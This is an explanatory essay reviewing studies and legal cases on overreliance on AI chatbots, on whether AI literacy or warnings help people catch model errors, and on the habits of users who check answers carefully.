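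People who know the risk don't always check, as a Delaware lawsuit, Leiske v. Kidd, shows. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The lawyer responsible admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and hadn't verified its citations. He then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Brinsa writes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees, so he probably knew the risk. One lawyer's case can't show whether such training works in general.

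### What people expect of a capable model

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated 40% higher.

The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to say which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of a third group who had GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it.

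That session taught prompting, so it didn't test whether knowledge of pretraining or contractors helps. The result does suggest that instruction can make people more willing to use a model without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers picked the task for its difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often consultants run into such problems. Current models may well solve this one.

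People find it hard to predict which problems a model will get wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then said whether they expected the same person or model to answer another correctly. They were fairly good at predicting this for people and much worse for models.

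The researchers then worked out which questions people would trust each model with. When mistakes had serious consequences, some larger models did worse on those questions than smaller ones. After seeing a model answer a difficult question, people trust it with other questions, including some it can't answer. Someone who knows that models learn skills in a different order than people do might be more cautious, but the study didn't test this.

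### Teaching people how models work

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 604 American adults without specialist knowledge to four groups. One group watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second group watched a video that presented them as tools, a third watched one that presented them as companions, and the fourth watched no video.

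Everyone then answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but that the area has a complete ban on diving.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and they followed it at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Overall, the videos did not change this, but people who watched the explanation of how models work were less inclined to follow Theta when it contradicted itself.

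This benefit is real but narrow. Noticing a contradiction requires close reading but no outside source, and Theta's answers cited none. But many invented facts are consistent with the sentences around them. These viewers would have been no more likely than anyone else to notice a false year of appointment for a village postmaster.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) taught participants how language models are trained by having them act as one for about 15 minutes. They predicted tokens, imitated example answers, and chose which of two acceptable replies a reward model would prefer, while the screen showed how their loss or reward changed. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants for a charitable donation, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel, though no real money was involved.

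Among the 274 participants analyzed, those who had played the game were less easily persuaded. Their odds of giving in were 42% lower, so in a group where half would otherwise give in, about 37% would. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

Besides explaining training, the game gave examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals. Players also rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbot. The game may just have made people more wary, because they also became less likely to give to the charity. The experiment gave participants no factual claims to look up, so it measured resistance to persuasion rather than checking.

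*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for science problems, at least in the short term. Pupils who hadn't attended often struggled to choose good prompts and challenge poor answers. The paper recommends teaching practical skills as well as how AI works. Its result can't be credited to an understanding of training alone.

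In a 2022 experiment with an older kind of AI, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people short tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. Some people who were already good at the task relied less on the model for unfamiliar kinds of cases, while people who were bad at it didn't change. Like the audit of references, this suggests that people need to know the subject to make much use of a warning about the model.

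There is almost no direct evidence that understanding a model's training makes people check its answers better. The two closest experiments found modest effects on other behaviour. Other trials may exist, and a shortage of evidence doesn't mean the knowledge is useless. To test this properly, researchers would teach one group about training and give another an equally long lesson on something else. They would then give both groups a search engine and chatbot answers containing errors the researchers already knew about, and record which claims people looked up.

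### AI literacy and overconfidence

Knowledge about AI may also make some people overconfident. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

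This was a correlation, so the experiment doesn't show that a lesson would make anyone overconfident. People who are confident by nature may read more about AI. But Chen and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment with the same videos. People who had watched the explanation of how models work felt more confident about getting models to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing (5.15 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they hadn't practised using a model in between.

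Results for students are mixed. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students who relied more on language models thought the models added more originality to their writing, and that this link was stronger among students with higher AI literacy. Students who depended on models also had more faith in their own abilities, but this link was weaker among students with higher literacy. Each of these differences explained less than 1% of the variation between students, and both concern students' beliefs about their work, not its quality.

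### Warnings and organisations' own chatbots

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, but it doesn't tell users where the mistakes are likely to be. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer, and finds that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, a standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general but were still influenced by its specific false claims.

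Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In one experiment the review covers, people given such descriptions for AI systems in three areas became better at spotting errors and deciding when to rely on the system. An airline, for example, could replace "This assistant can make mistakes" with "This assistant sometimes gets refund deadlines wrong, so check the fare rules before you book".

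This supports part of the case for learning about training, because people who understand training also have an idea of where to expect errors. But the descriptions in that experiment came from observing a particular system, so users didn't have to work out its weak points. Someone who knows how models are trained has to infer the weak points from that knowledge, and may get them wrong.

The review also helps explain why there is so little evidence. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their table measured whether people acted on the answer, but only six measured checking and two measured doubt. None compared topics within one experiment, so they don't show whether customers are more careful about, for example, a refund rule than about opening hours.

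People may have good reason to trust an organisation's own chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, but linked to a page on the airline's site that said he couldn't. Moffatt could have found the error by opening the link, but he had no obvious reason to trust one part of the airline's website less than another. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot gave its answer in 2022 and may not have used a modern language model, but customers face the same difficulty today.

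### What careful users do

People don't always check answers they doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when a task demands more time or attention than people have, they may rely on the model's output without checking it. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found signs of this in a 2025 survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work and described 936 tasks they had done with it. Some said they lacked the time to think critically about the output, or didn't see doing so as part of their job. Others said they didn't know enough about the subject to improve the answer.

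The survey also found that people who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. These are people's own accounts of their thinking, and they don't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first. A person might also reasonably think less about a task because the model is good at it.

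In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 participants, mostly students, use a chatbot to rank survival equipment by importance, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants could catch these errors with common sense in the first task, the article in the second and a web search in the third. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling and typing.

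Participants who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. After verifying a reply, they worked more independently, and they often edited the text they pasted. Those who let many errors through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's replies.

Some participants in the second group hesitated over a false claim. They asked a follow-up question, but they put it to the same chatbot that had made the claim, and then accepted the claim anyway.

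The careful participants may differ from the others in other ways, so the study can't show that copying their habits would make anyone else more accurate. But none of those habits requires knowing how a model was trained. Someone who had never heard of pretraining could still catch the planted errors in the summary by reading the article first.
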